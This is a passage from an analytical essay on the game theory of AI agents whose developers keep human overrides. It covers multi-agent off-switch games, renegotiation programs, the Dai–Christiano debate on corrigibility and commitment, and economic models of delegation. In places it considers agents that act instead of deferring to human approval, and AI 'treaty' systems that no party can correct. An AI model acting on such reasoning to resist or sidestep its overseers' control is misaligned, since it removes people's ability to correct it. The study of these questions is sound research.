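| **First agent waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First agent shuts off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first prefers waiting to acting, with payoffs of 5 and 4. Agrawal and colleagues call such an agent individually corrigible. When both agents are running, there are two equilibria in which neither randomises. In one, both wait and get 6 each, and in the other, both act and get 3 each. The second equilibrium holds because an agent that waits while the other acts gets only 2. A group counts as corrigible only if waiting together is an equilibrium and no agent prefers acting or shutting off to waiting in any equilibrium without randomisation. These two agents are each corrigible alone but not as a group, because in the second equilibrium each prefers acting to waiting.

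Agrawal and colleagues did not ask what happens if one nation discloses its override, but the answer can be worked out from their table. Suppose the first nation shows that its agent cannot act without a human's approval. The second agent then knows that the first will wait, since shutting off is worse for the first agent whatever the second does. Against a waiting agent, the second gets 6 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits too. One nation's disclosure therefore removes the bad equilibrium, even if the other nation discloses nothing.

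The value of disclosure depends on what the second nation believed beforehand. Let a be the probability it assigned to the first agent acting at once. Acting is worth 4 − a to the second agent and waiting is worth 6 − 4a, so the second agent waits if a is below 2/3. Disclosure changes the outcome only if the second nation was suspicious enough to put a above 2/3. Agrawal and colleagues think such suspicion is likely in a crisis, because developers make conservative assumptions about adversaries.

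The override here is a veto that applies unless a human lifts it. A button that stops the agent after it has started would offer much less reassurance, because the agent could do the damage before anyone pressed it. An approval requirement offers no reassurance if officials approve everything within seconds. In that case, *a* becomes the probability that they approve at once, and the same 2/3 threshold applies.

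This one-sided disclosure works because the second nation has nothing to gain by exploiting it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* reports a similar pattern in work by Kovařík and colleagues on agents that can give up some payoff to simulate each other. Simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but in other cases it can make both sides worse off by making new threats possible.

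The result depends on this condition and reverses once the payoff for acting against a waiting agent exceeds 6. Suppose that payoff is 7 instead of 4. If the first agent must wait, the second agent's best reply is now to act, which gives it 7 and leaves the first nation with 2. Without the disclosure, both would have acted and got 3 each, so the first nation is worse off for publicly committing its agent to wait.

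If neither agent shuts off, this altered game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 7, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 2. The first nation should then make its approval requirement conditional on the second nation having one too. By the earlier formula, it could tolerate up to a 3/4 probability that the second nation bypasses its own requirement.

### An agent's habit of waiting is weaker evidence

The main theorems of Agrawal and colleagues concern agents that wait because they prefer to, not because their code forces them to. The theorems also assume that all the agents and the human receive the same payoff. The rival nations in the paper's cyber example do not share a payoff, but the paper offers that example only as an illustration.

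The first theorem applies when the value of both agents acting is the sum of the values of each acting alone. In these cases, if each agent is corrigible on its own, it stays corrigible whatever the other does, and both waiting is an equilibrium. If each agent strictly prefers to wait when alone, both waiting is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises.

A second theorem shows that corrigibility can fail to carry over to multiple agents when the values of their actions don't simply add up. In one of the paper's examples, a single agent prefers to wait if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that depends on its uncertainty and how often it thinks the human makes mistakes. An agent that expects 0.4 will wait when alone. But if the two actions together produce an extra 0.15 and the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55, so it no longer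 waits. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because such small departures from additivity break the result.

This makes some disclosures more informative to a counterparty than others. Tests showing that Alder's agent defers to humans when it works alone don't establish that it will defer when Birch's agent is about to move. Code that blocks every action without a signature does establish this, as long as nobody can bypass it.

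No published version of the multi-agent off-switch game seems to include mutual code inspection. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agents choose simultaneously with fixed beliefs, and note that communication could help them coordinate or let one manipulate the other. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) presents an earlier version that includes a game between an attacking agent and a defending agent. Agrawal and colleagues describe the attacker as not knowing about the human at all, which is nearly the opposite of disclosure.

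### Renegotiation programs

Chicken is a harder case because a counterparty gains by holding firm against a developer that will back down. One response is to change what happens after a clash so that backing down no longer gives the counterparty everything it demanded.

The idea grew out of work by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They considered players who send representatives to play a game for them, and defined a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the representatives' instructions that is sure to leave every player at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played. For example, two countries on the brink of war over a territory might instead agree to a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning the territory as the war would, which spares both the fighting.

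In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé built this idea into programs that read each other. Each renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called the default, and a rule that maps bad outcomes to better ones. It runs as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
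2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It applies its own rule to that outcome and checks whether the other program's rule gives the same result.
4. If the results match, it plays its part in the improved outcome. If they don't, it does what its default would have done against the other's default.

Suppose the two firms that share the testing line can also choose a reduced schedule, which requires both to agree and gives each a payoff of 1. Alder's default is its conditional program from the Chicken example, and Birch's default always holds firm. These defaults clash, which would leave both firms with 0. If both programs propose the reduced schedule when their defaults clash, each firm gets 1.

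This differs from an ordinary override in what Birch can gain by holding firm. The table shows Birch's options when it can read Alder's code first.

| Alder's arrangement | Birch's payoff if it yields | Birch's payoff if it holds firm | Alder's payoff if Birch holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Override used to yield | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Renegotiation by both programs | 3 | 1 | 1 |

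Renegotiating gives Alder the same 1 as yielding, but it leaves Birch with 1 instead of 4. Birch therefore does better to yield in the first place, and Alder keeps its 3. A footnote in DiGiovanni's research agenda gives the general intuition that an agent creates no bad incentives if it falls back only to outcomes that are no better for the other side than conceding everything.

Renegotiation also reduces the cost of accidents. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Birch holds firm by mistake in the version of the testing-line game where a clash costs each firm 970,000 euros. Alder then averages −7 without an override, 1 with an override that it always uses to yield, and 2.8 if both programs renegotiate. The 2.8 requires a matching clause in Birch's program, which Birch may have left out if it was careless enough to hold firm by mistake.

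The two programs may propose different improvements. Alder might propose the reduced schedule while Birch proposes a coin toss that gives the winner nearly all of the best hours. Both proposals are better than an idle line, but the clash goes ahead because they don't match. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé therefore let each program list every improvement it would accept, with the list depending on the other program. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for both sides.

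Under its assumptions, their main theorem guarantees each player at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, meaning those that cannot be improved for one player without hurting another. In the testing-line game, that minimum is 1, the payoff for yielding when the other firm doesn't. The theorem therefore protects both firms from the clash but doesn't promise either the even split. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) presents the result as a way to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures between AIs that are sufficiently transparent to each other.

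### Does flexibility attract higher demands?

A firm might still worry that offering a fallback will make the other side bolder. DiGiovanni answers with a condition he calls participation independence, under which an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part in the renegotiation. In one of his examples, two AIs bargain over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share, and the other demands 80 percent and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands and add only that, if the demands clash, both AIs propose to fight for control without the device.

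If Birch's program meets this condition, Alder loses nothing by adding a renegotiation clause to its own program. Birch's program would have made the same demand without the clause, so the clause can only replace a clash with a better outcome. Alder can check the condition by reading Birch's code, and can refuse the fallback to any program that demands more from firms that offer a fallback.

But the code does not show why Birch chose its demand. Suppose the firms submit their programs at the same time, and Birch thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Alder's program will hold firm in response and a 70 percent chance that it will always yield. Without renegotiation, Birch expects 2.8 from holding firm, less than the 3 it gets by yielding. If a clash would lead to the reduced schedule, Birch expects 3.1 from holding firm, so it holds firm. If Alder's program does the same, Alder gets 1 instead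 of 3.

Birch's program can pass the participation test here, because it holds firm whether or not Alder's contains the clause. However, Birch changed its choice of program because it expected a milder outcome. DiGiovanni's separate condition for this, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. He considers the argument for this condition less clear, and he leaves open whether counterparties would insist on it. In the testing-line example, Alder would have good reason to insist on it, but would need evidence of how Birch's managers made their decision, in addition to the code they submitted.

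### What the guarantee assumes

The results on renegotiation programs rest on several assumptions:

- Each side can read the other's program exactly, including how it would have responded to different programs.
- The sides submit their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by moving first.
- Everyone knows the payoffs, and every program finishes running.
- Nobody expects the other side to punish a program for being willing to renegotiate.
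- A player that expects the same payoff with or without the clause will include it.
- For the payoff floor, the selection rule must also be consistent: adding options that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice must not leave anyone worse off.

*Update for readers*, a note added to a summary of the work, reports an objection from Lukas Finnveden to the assumption about punishment. In the version with lists, a program adds its fallback outcomes whatever the other program's list looks like, so the other side risks little by shortening its own list and pressing for more. DiGiovanni accepts in his agenda that the unconditional offer "invites exploitation" and that the algorithm needs reworking. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't respond to it by bargaining harder. The note calls this fix promising but does not express much confidence in it.

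Programs as large as modern AI systems are also hard to read exactly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. A signed record of whether Alder's head of purchasing sent an override message might support such a commitment, but it would reach Birch too late to affect the current deal.

The theorems don't cover overrides, because they assume that the submitted programs choose the actions. If Alder's head of purchasing can still order the agent to yield, Birch can leave out the renegotiation clause, hold firm and get its payoff of 4. Stopping the agent has the same effect if Birch then gets the hours it demanded. Alder's program could instead treat a stop as a clash, so that the reduced schedule takes over if Birch's program has accepted it in advance. Alder could then stop a faulty agent without rewarding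 Birch for holding firm. Alder would also have no bargaining reason to stop its agent if Birch yields, because that would cut Alder's payoff from 3 to 1.

Approval requirements can cause the opposite problem by blocking a fallback that both sides would want. An AI can make threats less harmful by adopting a surrogate goal, a new concern that threateners can target instead of what it originally valued. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war left no humans to ask, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. That exception would limit the override, and a counterparty reading the code would see exactly when the AI may act without approval.

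## The case that the developer's own credibility decides the matter

The third view is that Birch learns nothing important when it finds the override in Alder's code, contrary to the assumption behind both earlier arguments. An agent that always obeys its developer is only as reliable as that developer, so Birch has to judge Alder's people and their incentives, which it already needed to do before reading the code.

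### The exchange between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano

A short statement of this view appears in the comments under Paul Christiano's post *Corrigibility* (2017). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the same title as Soares and colleagues but defined corrigibility more broadly, to include keeping people informed about the AI's behaviour and helping them stay in effective control of their resources.

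The cryptographer Wei Dai asked whether corrigibility in this sense rules out a benefit many people hope for from AI. AIs may be able to cooperate better than humans because they can be more transparent to one another. But if humans keep control of the resources, they can override any commitment their AI makes, so one AI could never trust another more than it trusts the person behind that other AI.

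In the chip deal, let t be the probability that Alder lets the release go ahead when it is free to stop it. Birch can tolerate an override probability of up to 2/3, so it should cooperate if t is at least 1/3. The same threshold would apply if Birch were dealing with the head of purchasing by telephone. If Alder is self-interested and has nothing to lose by reneging, t is 0.

The effect of disclosure depends on t and on what Birch assumed beforehand. Suppose that before seeing the code, Birch thought Alder had an override with probability z. Birch would have put its chance of getting the chips at 1 − z(1 − t), and disclosure lowers that to t. If t is 0.95, the drop is at most 5 percentage points. If Birch assumes that every sensible developer keeps an override, z is close to 1 and the drop is small whatever t is.

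But suppose t is 0.2 and z was 0.5. Birch's estimate then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, which is below 1/3, so there is no deal. Disclosure matters greatly to a developer whom others distrust and whose override they did not expect.

Dai's limit also assumes that the human can always step in. Suppose Alder would renege on half of all deals if it could, but its staff can react in time in only one deal out of five. Alder then stops 10 percent of releases, so Birch can rely on the agent much more than on Alder.

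Christiano replied that Dai had combined two problems that are better kept separate: whether people can delegate effectively to an AI, and whether they can use AI to make binding commitments. If some mechanism can bind a person, that person can accept the commitment first and then delegate the work to a corrigible AI.

For example, Alder and Birch might sign an ordinary contract under which a firm that keeps its batch pays the other 15,000 euros. If Birch releases, Alder gets 3 by releasing and 2.5 by keeping. If Birch keeps, Alder gets 1.5 by releasing and 1 by keeping, since the two payments cancel out when both firms keep. Releasing is better for Alder either way, and the same is true for Birch. Neither firm has to read any code, and both can keep complete control of their agents.

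The contract changes Alder's reasons for using the override, but Alder can still use it for safety. If Alder discovers that shipping the chips would break an export law and cost it 200,000 euros in fines, it can stop the agent and pay the 15,000 euros.

### When the AI is supposed to be the binding device

Christiano's answer depends on there being some other way to bind Alder. Two firms under the same courts usually have one. Firms in different countries may not, because if suing costs 20,000 euros, a claim for 15,000 euros isn't worth bringing. The two nations whose AI systems guard against cyberthreats have no court above them, so they can't follow the advice to bind the humans first. Code that each side can inspect may be their most promising means of commitment.

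Christiano acknowledged a form of this difficulty when he imagined a "treaty AI" that enforces an agreement between two parties. He accepted that it could not be corrigible to either of them, and considered this a major reason to find such a system a bit scary. He often pictured a judiciary holding the override instead, even if it was too slow and expensive to enforce the treaty itself. But he noted that designing the judiciary would raise the same questions again.

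So the separation is logically sound, but it does not recover the benefit Dai was asking about. Corrigible agents can carry out any agreement their developers could already make binding, but Dai was asking about agreements the developers could not have made binding without AI. In those cases, the same program would have to obey Alder and also make Alder keep its word, and it cannot do both if Alder orders it to keep the chips.

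However, Alder's purchasing agent can stay corrigible while a separate device outside Alder's control holds whatever secures the deal. The enclosure that Ciliberto and colleagues describe does this when it holds the travel agency's fee, as does any form of escrow. The only part Alder cannot correct is then a small program with one task. Alder still could not fix a mistake in that program, and a device that enforced a treaty between states would have to be far more capable than one that pays a fee.

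### Delegates whose contracts nobody can see

Economists study a similar problem called strategic delegation. A principal hires a delegate to play a game for it and writes a contract that gives the delegate incentives the principal doesn't have. The developer corresponds to the principal, the AI agent to the delegate and the program to the contract. An override resembles renegotiation, which means changing a contract after the parties have signed it.

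*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates strategic delegation with an ultimatum game. Suppose Birch makes a low or a high offer, which Alder accepts or refuses. If Alder accepts a low offer, Birch gets $5 and Alder gets $1. If Alder accepts a high offer, Birch gets $1 and Alder gets $5. If Alder refuses, both get nothing.

This game has two Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. In one, Birch offers low and Alder accepts. In the other, Birch offers high because Alder's strategy is to refuse anything less. The second relies on a threat that would cost Alder $1 to carry out. Only the first is subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan remains in its own interest at every point the game could reach.

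A delegate can make the threat credible. Suppose Alder's contract pays its delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. If Birch can read the contract and nobody can change it, Birch offers high. Alder gains as long as the delegate's fee and the cost of hiring total less than $4. A readable program that nobody can override would work the same way.

Much of this advantage disappears if Birch cannot see the contract. Koçkesen and Ok report that Michael Katz proved in 1991 that delegating through an unobservable contract doesn't change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. In the chip deal, the only such outcome is that both firms keep their batches. So if Birch can't read Alder's program, both firms will keep their batches whatever Alder has written.

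Under Katz's theorem, a contract that the other side cannot see may still affect the outcome in games with several Nash outcomes. In the ultimatum game, suppose Birch knows that Alder has hired a delegate but not whether the contract is tough, like the one above, or weak, paying the delegate for accepting any offer. A high offer gives Birch $1 for certain. A low offer gives Birch $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough. Birch should therefore offer high if it thinks the probability of a tough contract is above 4/5.

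Koçkesen and Ok argued that Birch has good reason to think so. Alder could have accepted a low offer by itself, so it would hardly pay a delegate to do the same. Hiring one therefore suggests that the contract is tough. This reasoning is less convincing for AI agents, because a firm may run one simply to save staff time. It also assumes, as Koçkesen and Ok state openly, that Alder and its delegate do not renegotiate once the game has begun.

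### What renegotiation does to a commitment

*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) drops that assumption. A contract helps Alder by committing it to do something it would otherwise regret, such as refusing a low offer. But if Birch does offer low, Alder and the other party to the contract can both gain by cancelling the contract and sharing what the refusal would have wasted. Birch can foresee this, so if nothing obstructs renegotiation, the contract has no strategic effect and only the subgame perfect outcomes of the original game can occur.

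This is close to a formal version of Dai's limit. When Alder can freely change its agent's decision at any point, the outcome is the same as if Alder were playing without an agent. In the chip deal, both firms keep their batches. In the testing-line game, if Birch moves first, Birch holds firm and Alder yields. In the delivery-contract example, Alder's threat to cancel fails and Birch keeps its money.

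Christiano's answer fits the same model. The "original game" includes every consequence the developer faces, so a penalty of 15,000 euros for keeping the chips changes the game and makes releasing them subgame perfect. A valuable reputation can have the same effect. An override undoes a commitment that exists only in the program, but not one that the developer would want to honour when the time came.

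Gerratana and Koçkesen also found commitments that survive renegotiation. Their example is a similar ultimatum game in which the responder gets 3 from accepting a high offer, 1 from accepting a low one and 0 from refusing a low one. The responder plays for itself but has signed a contract with a neutral third party. Suppose the responder is again Alder and the third party requires an expected payment of 0.2 to take part. The table gives Alder's payoff after any payments, followed by the third party's. The 0.2 and the penalty of 1.5 in the first contract are illustrative.

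| | Alder accepts a high offer | Alder accepts a low offer | Alder refuses a low offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract covers both the offer and the reply** | 2.8, 0.2 | −0.5, 1.5 | −0.2, 0.2 |
| **Contract covers only the reply** | 2.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, −0.8 |

Under the first contract, Alder owes 1.5 if it accepts a low offer, so it would rather refuse. If nobody could renegotiate, Birch would therefore offer high. But after a low offer, Alder can propose paying the third party 0.7 for permission to accept. The third party then gets 0.7 instead of 0.2, and Alder gets 0.3 instead of −0.2, so both agree. Birch expects this and offers low.

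The second contract is for a third party that can see Alder's reply but not Birch's offer. It works like insurance against a breakdown. Alder pays 0.2 if it accepts and receives 0.8 if it refuses. After a low offer, Alder gets 0.8 either way, and in the equilibrium it refuses.

Here too, a low offer gives Alder and the third party a reason to renegotiate. Alder could propose that the third party pay it 0.3 whatever happens, and Alder would then accept the offer. That would save the third party 0.5. But Alder would also want this change after a high offer, when it would cost the third party 0.5. The third party cannot tell which offer Birch made and expects it was high, so it turns Alder down. The original contract stands, and Birch does better to make a high offer.

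The commitment holds because Alder cannot prove that Birch made a low offer. It would fail if the third party could see the offer, or if the offer could be verified later so that the contract could cover it. Gerratana and Koçkesen checked that the result does not depend on unreasonable suspicion. It holds under the intuitive criterion, a standard refinement that rules out attributing a surprising proposal to someone who could not have gained from making it.

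A commitment can fail even when the third party can't see the first player's move. In a second example, a version of the battle of the sexes (a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes), the second player wants to commit to one action whatever the first player does. The third party therefore expects the same payment whichever move the first player has made. It doesn't need to know that move to prefer a proposal that pays it half a unit more, so it accepts and the commitment fails. In the ultimatum game, the commitment depended on the first player's move, so it mattered that the third party didn't know that move.

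A contract that covers only Alder's own action can also do less than a conditional program. In the testing-line game, Alder would like to yield if Birch yields and hold firm if Birch holds firm. The contract must make holding firm at least 1 more expensive than yielding to get the first response, and at least 1 cheaper to get the second. No payment that depends only on Alder's action can do both, but a program can produce both responses because it reads Birch's program before choosing.

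Other obstacles to renegotiation can also preserve a commitment. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe a model by Mathias Dewatripont in which a firm tries to keep a rival out of its market by signing a public contract with a labour union. After the rival has decided whether to enter, the union may propose new terms, but by then the firm has private information about its own payoffs. The union cannot be sure which terms would suit the firm, so the old contract can keep some of its deterrent effect.

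### Would a developer believe its own agent?

In an AI setting, the uninformed party might be the developer. Suppose a counterparty makes a low offer. The agent's program tells it to refuse, but the agent asks the developer for permission to accept. A developer that can't check the agent's report may decline to override the program. If the counterparty expects this, it gains nothing by offering low.

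With the payoffs above and no side contract, stepping in raises Alder's payoff from 0 to 1 if the agent's report is correct. But if the agent misread the exchange, or Birch was bluffing and about to offer high, ordering the agent to accept the low terms cuts Alder's payoff from 3 to 1. Alder should therefore step in only if it thinks the report is at least 2/3 likely to be right. Below that level, Alder's doubts keep it from stepping in and so protect it from exploitation, even though its override works perfectly.

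Under mutual code inspection, though, such doubts are unlikely to last. Alder can read Birch's program and see that it holds firm. Birch also benefits if Alder steps in, so it has good reason to help Alder confirm the report. The delegate in the economic model would gain by lying about the offer, but a corrigible agent should report honestly. A developer could choose to receive no reports during negotiations, but Christiano's definition of corrigibility includes keeping people informed, and the developer would also miss the faults that its override exists to correct.

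A larger weakness of the comparison is that renegotiation needs the consent of two parties, while an override needs only one. In the ultimatum example, the commitment survived because the third party refused. When Alder's head of purchasing sends a signed message, nobody else has to agree. The results in which renegotiation destroys a commitment therefore apply even more strongly to overrides, and those in which a reluctant partner preserves it may not apply at all. Requiring an outsider's consent to an override would make it more like renegotiation.

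Parties renegotiate when both expect to gain, but a developer may stop an agent because it is malfunctioning, even at a loss. A counterparty that predicts overrides from the developer's commercial interest alone will therefore miss some of them.

### When the last change comes before the last look

In *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, Merzoni (2008) found a setting in which the power to change contracts helps both sides cooperate. Alder's power to rewrite its program may therefore not always be a handicap in negotiations.

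The setting is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to make. The price falls as total output rises. The owners let managers, who know the size of the market, choose output, and publish the formulas that determine the managers' pay. A formula that rewards revenue more than profit leads a manager to produce more, which leads the rival firm to produce less.

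Merzoni's formulas give the following results in a worked example where each firm's profit per unit is 60 minus the two firms' combined output.

| | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Owners choose output themselves | 20 | 400 |
| Managers choose under public contracts that nobody can change | 24 | 288 |
| Output that maximises the firms' joint profit | 15 | 450 |

When both owners commit to manager contracts that nobody can change, each makes its manager aggressive, and both firms end up worse off than if neither had delegated.

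Merzoni then added a round of renegotiation. The owners choose contracts, which become public. If an owner and manager agree to renegotiate, or if a manager forces renegotiation by threatening to quit, both firms write new contracts. The final contracts also become public before the managers choose output.

Suppose both owners start with contracts that pay the managers just enough to stay and lead each firm to produce 15 units. If one owner could switch to an aggressive contract while the other's stayed fixed, the first owner's profit would rise to about 703. But the switch would lower the price and with it the rival manager's pay. The rival manager would threaten to leave, both firms would renegotiate, and each would end up with a profit of 288, so neither owner has reason to switch.

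Every symmetric outcome from 24 units per firm down to 15 can therefore be an equilibrium. Merzoni suggested that owners would settle on 15 because it is the obvious choice, but this is not part of the proof. The model also allows only one round of renegotiation, in which both firms take part at once. He mentions a related 2006 result by Katz, in which cooperation prevails because each contract can depend on the other. Those contracts closely resemble conditional programs.

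In this model, two firms "cooperate" by restricting supply and charging their customers more. Merzoni concluded that antitrust authorities should probably look at delegation contracts. The same caution applies to pricing agents whose developers show each other the agents' code and their own power to revise it.

In *Competing Vertical Structures* (1995), Caillaud, Jullien and Picard studied contracts that principals announce in public and can then renegotiate in secret. In their model, the delegates have private information about themselves and choose their actions at the same time. An announcement can still work as a commitment, but only in some games, depending on whether a more aggressive action by one delegate makes the other more or less aggressive, and on whether the opponent's action directly helps or harms the principal.

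An announced contract can matter even if it can be changed secretly, because the delegate may insist on it and so must agree to any replacement. An AI agent that accepts every rewrite does not protect its published program in this way.

The order of events explains much of the difference between the two results.

| | What the other side sees first | Changes after that | What the other side sees before play |
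|---|---|---|---|
| **Caillaud and colleagues** | Announced contracts | Secret renegotiation, before or after delegates learn their private information | Nothing new |
| **Merzoni** | Initial contracts | Renegotiation of both firms' contracts | The final contracts |
| **Alder's override** | Alder's program | A signed message at any time before the agent acts | Nothing new |

In Merzoni's model, the last contract change comes before the last inspection, so each manager responds to the contract that governs the other. He notes that secret renegotiation would destroy this. An owner that could secretly change its manager's contract would do so, and the rival, knowing this, would stop believing the published version.

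With its override line, Alder is in the same position as the principals Caillaud and colleagues studied, except that it has no delegate who can object. For the current deal, Birch therefore has to rely on Alder's reputation, any penalty Alder would pay, or Alder being too slow to intervene.

A rewrite need not cause this problem. The firms could revise their programs as often as they liked, exchange the final versions, and use hardware attestation to confirm that those versions are running. Neither would need an equivalent of Merzoni's discontented manager. If Alder's revision made the deal worse for Birch, Birch could revise its own program before the final exchange, and Alder would see the new version before either agent acted.

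## Whether an override can be hidden, and what silence reveals

All three views assume that Birch learns about the override from Alder's code. But Alder could delete the line about the signed message and keep the same power outside the code, for instance by having an engineer ready to switch off the server. Whether this would fool Birch depends on what Birch infers from code that shows no override.

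### The unravelling argument

Economists have a standard argument, called unravelling, that hiding fails. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The buyer knows that the seller knows how many apples are in a box, and the seller can keep quiet but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore gains nothing by holding back and discloses the true number.

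Grossman chose a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that any missing fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

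In the testing-line game, where each firm's agent either yields or holds firm, a firm would want to show that it has no override. If Alder had none and could prove it, it could offer the proof, and Birch might then treat silence from any other firm as an admission that it has one.

But firms without overrides need a reason to prove that they have none. Let h be the share of agents whose developers have an override and would use it to yield. Birch does better by holding firm only if it puts the chance that it faces such an agent above 3/4. If h is 0.4, Birch yields to silent agents anyway, so a firm without an override gains nothing by proving it. This differs from Grossman's market, where every extra apple raises the price, because here the outcome changes only when Birch's estimate crosses 3/4.

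Birch can give firms without overrides a reason to prove it by announcing that it will hold firm against any agent that offers no proof. Those firms then offer proof, and Birch yields to them and gets 3. It holds firm against the rest and gets 4, so its average rises from 3 to 3 + h, or 3.4 here. The announcement is credible because, once every firm that can offer proof has done so, any firm that stays silent must have an override.

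### Alder can prove the wrong thing

The argument fails if the proof does not exist. Alder can prove that it has an override by showing Birch the line of code or by using the override while Birch watches. But it cannot prove in a comparable way that it has no override, because that is a claim about everyone who could interfere with the agent.

The apple seller can prove that a box holds at least six apples, and wants the buyer to believe the number is high. Alder can prove that it has at least a certain amount of control over its agent, but in the testing-line game it wants Birch to believe it has no more than that. A buyer who assumes the worst about the apples arrives at the right number, but if Birch assumes the worst about Alder, it concludes that Alder has complete control, whatever the code contains. Birch would conclude the same about every other firm, so scepticism wouldn't help it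 tell them apart.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) observes that unravelling fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye with a 1985 disclosure model in which silence looks the same as ignorance. A sender with bad news can then hide among senders who have no news. Similarly, a firm with an override can hide among firms that have no override but cannot prove it.

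*Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez, 2014) defines a class of games in which full disclosure is possible in equilibrium exactly when the available evidence is rich enough. Whether disputes over overrides belong to that class is an open question, but they lack evidence that a firm without an override could show and a firm with a well-hidden one could not.

### The mechanism and its context

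Birch can inspect Alder's program, which is the mechanism, but its confidence that the chips will arrive also depends on the context, meaning everything that connects the program's output to the delivery. After the program passes inspection, someone could replace it, cut its power, tell the warehouse to ignore its release order or call back the truck. The program's code shows none of this. Hardware attestation can rule out a secret replacement, but Birch still has to ask who controls the building, the warehouse and the truck.

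Even the mechanism is open to some doubt. Tristan Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs, and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept an invalid proof. Developers have since fixed those bugs. Birch can guard against such faults by running several independent checkers on the same proof. It has no similar check for the context, because nobody can give it a complete list of the people and machines involved.

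The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, is an example of an override outside the code. A few months after its launch in 2016, attackers drained about $50 million through a flaw that let them withdraw money repeatedly before the contract had updated their balance. The Ethereum community then changed the blockchain itself, in a hard fork, to return the investors' money. An investor who had studied only the fund's contract would not have found the power to do this, because it belonged to the people who maintained and ran the network.

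Nearly every agent has some override of this kind, so Birch learns little from knowing that one exists. More useful questions are how many people would have to cooperate, how quickly they could act and how much trouble it would cause them. The fork needed broad agreement across a network of strangers, who would hardly go to that trouble over a batch of chips. Alder's warehouse manager needs only a phone call from the head of purchasing. Birch can treat the risk of a fork as close to zero, but the risk from the warehouse manager could be as serious as the override line it was looking for in the code.

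### What an automatic checker can decide

Even with a better checker, Birch could not always settle the part of the question that concerns code. Nayebi's undecidability result shows that no checker can always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave. The proof takes any computer program P and builds an agent that stays idle while P runs and does something forbidden if P ever stops. A checker that always gave the right answer for such agents could also tell whether any program ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve in general.

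By analogy, Alder could hide an override behind a long calculation. The program would ignore unsigned messages until the calculation finished, and Birch might be unable to tell whether it would ever finish.

Nayebi proved that a randomised procedure can check an agent in a manageable time if it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. The result also allows a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the agent passes without revealing anything else about it. A developer could therefore keep its model's weights and its users' records private. Nayebi considers the method practical over thousands of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), the length of many current safety tests. A single decision about a batch of chips might well fit within that length.

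Still, Nayebi's check answers a different question from Birch's. It tests whether an agent ever breaks the rules of corrigibility, for example by disabling its off switch, and a pass shows that the agent submits to control. In the testing-line game, Alder wants to prove that least of all. The check also applies to an agent together with a description of its environment, so it covers the warehouse manager only if the description includes the manager.

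Undecidability is also less of an obstacle in a negotiation, because the theorem concerns arbitrary agents and Birch can refuse any agent it cannot verify. It can insist on a short program in a restricted language. Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to such agents, but a counterparty that holds something the developer urgently needs is in a good position to demand one.

### What silence is worth in Chicken

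If firms cannot prove that they have no override, Birch learns nothing from silence in the testing-line game. Firms with overrides keep quiet because disclosure would hurt them, and firms without overrides keep quiet because they have no proof to offer. Birch's estimate therefore stays at h. The table gives Alder's payoff in each case, assuming as before that Alder's program yields to programs that yield and holds firm against the rest.

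| | Alder has an override | Alder has no override |
|---|---|---|
| **Absence is provable and Birch demands proof** | 1 | 3 |
| **Absence is unprovable, h below 3/4** | 3 | 3 |
| **Absence is unprovable, h above 3/4** | 1 | 0 |

Hiding an override protects Alder only in the middle row. Once h passes 3/4, Birch holds firm against everyone. A developer with an override then gives way and gets 1. Developers that really gave up control but can't convince anyone do worst, because they can't stop the clash and get 0.

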